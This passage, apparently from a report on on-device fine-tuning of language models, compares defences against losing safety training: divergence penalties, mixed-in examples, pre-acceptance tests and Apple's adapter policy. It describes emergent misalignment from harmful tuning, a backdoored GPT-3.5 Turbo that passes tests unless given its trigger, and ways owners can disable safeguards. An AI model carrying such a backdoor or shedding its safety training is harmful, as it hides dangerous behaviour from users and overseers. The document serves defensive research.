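The distance a model's parameters move is also a poor guide to how much it forgets. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small network to sort digits into odd and even and to recognise clothing, then trained it further on digits alone. Of the measurements they tested, those of parameter change accounted for 34–58% of the variation in how much accuracy the network lost on clothing. Some large changes caused no forgetting, while some small ones did.

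### Penalising changes in the answers

In the same experiment, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new models' answers accounted for 96% of the variation. Shenfeld and colleagues measured it only on the digits, so it predicted the effect on clothing images without using any of them. In language models, it accounted for 71%.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship between divergence and forgetting in language models, with a correlation of 0.52. A linear fit would explain about 27% of the variation, and a larger divergence didn't always mean more forgetting. Both studies measured lost skills, such as general knowledge and following instructions, so neither directly shows how well divergence predicts a loss of refusals.

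Training can penalise this divergence. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, minimise

$$L_{\text{data}}(\theta)+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\theta,\theta_0)$$

where $L_{\text{data}}$ is the ordinary training error, $\theta$ is the model during tuning and $\theta_0$ is the original. The program calculates the divergence on the tuning examples themselves. If the device trains an adapter, it can get the original model's answers by running each example again with the adapter switched off, which needs little extra memory.

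Kaczér and colleagues tuned Qwen2.5-7B on subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine or security. They then asked it unrelated questions and counted misaligned answers. Separate tests checked whether each method still allowed the model to learn harmless tasks:

| Method | Misaligned answers, average of four datasets | Algebra with swapped symbols | Questions in Faroese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tuning | 18.8% | 30.0% | 41.6% |
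| Penalty on changes in internal activity | 18.8% | 29.4% | 39.5% |
| Divergence penalty | 1.6% | 0% | 44.6% |
| 5% ordinary examples, chosen at random | 2.2% | 28.5% | 40.9% |
| 5% ordinary examples, specially selected | 1.0% | 36.1% | 40.3% |

The last two columns show the share of correct answers. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

The divergence penalty prevented most of the harm, but it also stopped the model from learning algebra in which the usual symbols had new meanings. The correct answers there were very unlikely under the original model, so the penalty applied to them as it would to any other large change. It didn't interfere with learning Faroese, even though the original model could hardly answer questions in it, so the problem may be limited to unusual tasks.

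A penalty on changes in internal activity had almost no effect, even though it also compares the tuned model with the original on the tuning data. Keeping the tuned model close to the original helps only if the measure of closeness captures the behaviour that matters.

The divergence penalty also protected the model on questions outside the tuning data, but it isn't guaranteed to do so for every harmful request. Kaczér and colleagues cite evidence that a short period of training without the penalty can bring the misalignment back, so a device would have to apply the penalty every time it tunes the model.

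Li and colleagues had tried a divergence penalty in Ditto and found no improvement over a plain distance penalty. But they measured performance on the devices' own tasks, so their result doesn't contradict the evidence that divergence predicts forgetting better than distance does.

### Mixing in other examples

A device can also train on examples of good behaviour alongside the owner's data. Qi and colleagues added harmful requests paired with refusals when they tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo:

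- With 100 harmful examples, adding 100 refusals reduced the harmful-answer rate from 91.8% to 23.0%.
- With the ten obedience examples, adding ten refusals reduced it from 87.3% to 13.0%.
- With Alpaca, adding 250 refusals reduced it from 31.8% to 21.8%, and adding 1,000 did no better.

The rate never returned to its original level. Qi and colleagues suggest that a few refusal examples can't replace the more elaborate safety training the model had received.

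Kaczér and colleagues used ordinary questions with good answers, so the added examples don't have to be refusals. For their best method, they chose answers that were likely under their original model but unlikely under deliberately misaligned ones, then removed any refusals, which had made the tuned model less coherent. For 5,400 tuning examples, the extra 5% is only 270, few enough to store on a phone. The tuned model still gave incoherent answers to about 13% of general questions, compared with 18% after ordinary tuning and 1% with the divergence penalty.

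This seems the most practical starting point for limiting accidental damage, because it hardly restricts what the owner can teach the model. Its effect is harder to predict on inputs unlike the added examples.

### Testing a new version and going back

A device that keeps all its changes in an adapter can undo them by removing the adapter, and the owner loses only their own personalisation. But the device needs a way to detect when the adapter should be removed.

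Google's researchers designed a test for this decision. Wang and colleagues tuned a next-word model with 1.4 million parameters on people's phones. Each phone:

1. set aside the most recent 20% of its data
2. measured the original model's accuracy on that part
3. tuned the model on the older 80%
4. measured the new model's accuracy on the recent part and reported the difference

The phone can then accept the new model only if it does better than the old one. With the best settings, average accuracy rose from 16.6% to 19.0%, and 47% of users gained at least two percentage points. Another choice of settings reduced the average by 1.9 points, so personalisation can make a model worse. The experiment did not test the models in live typing.

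This test measures accuracy on the owner's typical text, which rarely includes harmful requests. A safety test needs its own requests and some way to judge the answers. Cao and colleagues used judges with 27 and 31 billion parameters, which are far too large for most phones. They also used 288 harmful requests with answers of up to 128 tokens, so a phone would have to generate up to 37,000 tokens per test. At 20 tokens per second, this would take up to about half an hour.

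Testing a typical tuned model in a laboratory takes fewer resources but doesn't show how the model on each phone will behave. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, changing only the random seed altered the harmful-answer rate by up to 26 points. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports that safety evaluations become less consistent after tuning.

A backdoor can pass even a careful test, in which case a device that accepted the update would have no reason to go back to the old model. Qi and colleagues built a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave harmful answers to 4.2% of requests without a secret trigger, not far above the original model's 1.8%. When the requests included the trigger, the rate was 63.3%.

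### What Apple has allowed

Apple's speech recognition adapts to each device's owner. *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (2021) describes a program that builds a separate language model for each device from data that stays on that device. Apple adjusts only the program's settings, which are the same for everyone, using results that devices report. Apple can therefore improve personalisation without seeing any one person's model.

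Apple lets app developers train adapters for the general language model built into its devices. According to Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* page, they do this on a Mac or a Linux machine, not on the phone from each owner's data. Each adapter takes up about 160 MB and works with only one version of the model. Developers can train and test adapters freely but need Apple's permission to deploy them in an app. Apple tells them to evaluate each adapter for safety, but the page doesn't set a pass mark.

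This arrangement avoids several problems of local tuning. The developer can test the finished adapter on a large computer before anyone uses it, and every user of an app with the same model version can receive the same adapter. But a bad adapter would harm all of those users instead of only one.

Apple has since ended the arrangement. The last version of the training software doesn't work with Apple's version 27 operating systems, and a reply in *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, confirms that those systems no longer support adapters. Apple now offers Core AI, tools for running developers' own models on its devices, and lets apps use other providers' models through the same interface as its own. The limits on those models depend on whoever supplies them.

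### When the owner controls the device

All of these methods can work against an outsider or accidental damage, because neither can alter the training program. An owner with full control of the device can change the program to set the penalty to zero, delete the added examples, skip the test or keep an adapter that failed it. Rules that allow only biases or a few selected weights to change have the same weakness. If the owner can copy the model's parameters, they can also tune the copy on another computer with their own program.

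A developer can make training away a model's refusals less useful to attackers without preventing it. With the defence in *Fool's Gold* (2026), attackers could still train an open model to comply, but more than half of the resulting answers contained serious errors.

Trusted hardware can prove to a server which program produced an update, but it can't stop the device's owner from running an altered copy elsewhere. No software limit on the device can guarantee that that owner's model keeps its safety training. The operator can still refuse the device's updates, or limit them on the server, so that the owner's changes have little or no effect on anyone else's model.
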